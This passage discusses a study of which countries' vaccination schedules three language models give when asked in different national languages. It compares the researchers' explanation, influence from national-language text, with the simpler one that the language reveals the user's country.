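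Waight and colleagues ran one test outside politics, on vaccination schedules. They asked three models at what age children should receive particular doses, using the main languages of 59 countries and not naming any country. The models gave the American schedule in 65% to 78% of cases. Even for doses where the country's official advice differed from the American advice, they gave the American schedule 51% to 69% of the time. But among countries that did not follow the American schedule, the more exclusive a language was to one country, the more likely the models were to give that country's recommendation.

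The researchers interpret this as a sign that health ministries influence models through text in their national languages. A simpler possibility is that models may use the language of a question to infer the user's country. A question in Icelandic almost certainly comes from someone in Iceland, whereas one in Spanish could come from any of about 20 countries. A language used in only one country is therefore a better clue to which schedule the user needs, even if the model learned all the schedules from an English table. The researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding country labels to English questions, as Jeripity Venkata did.
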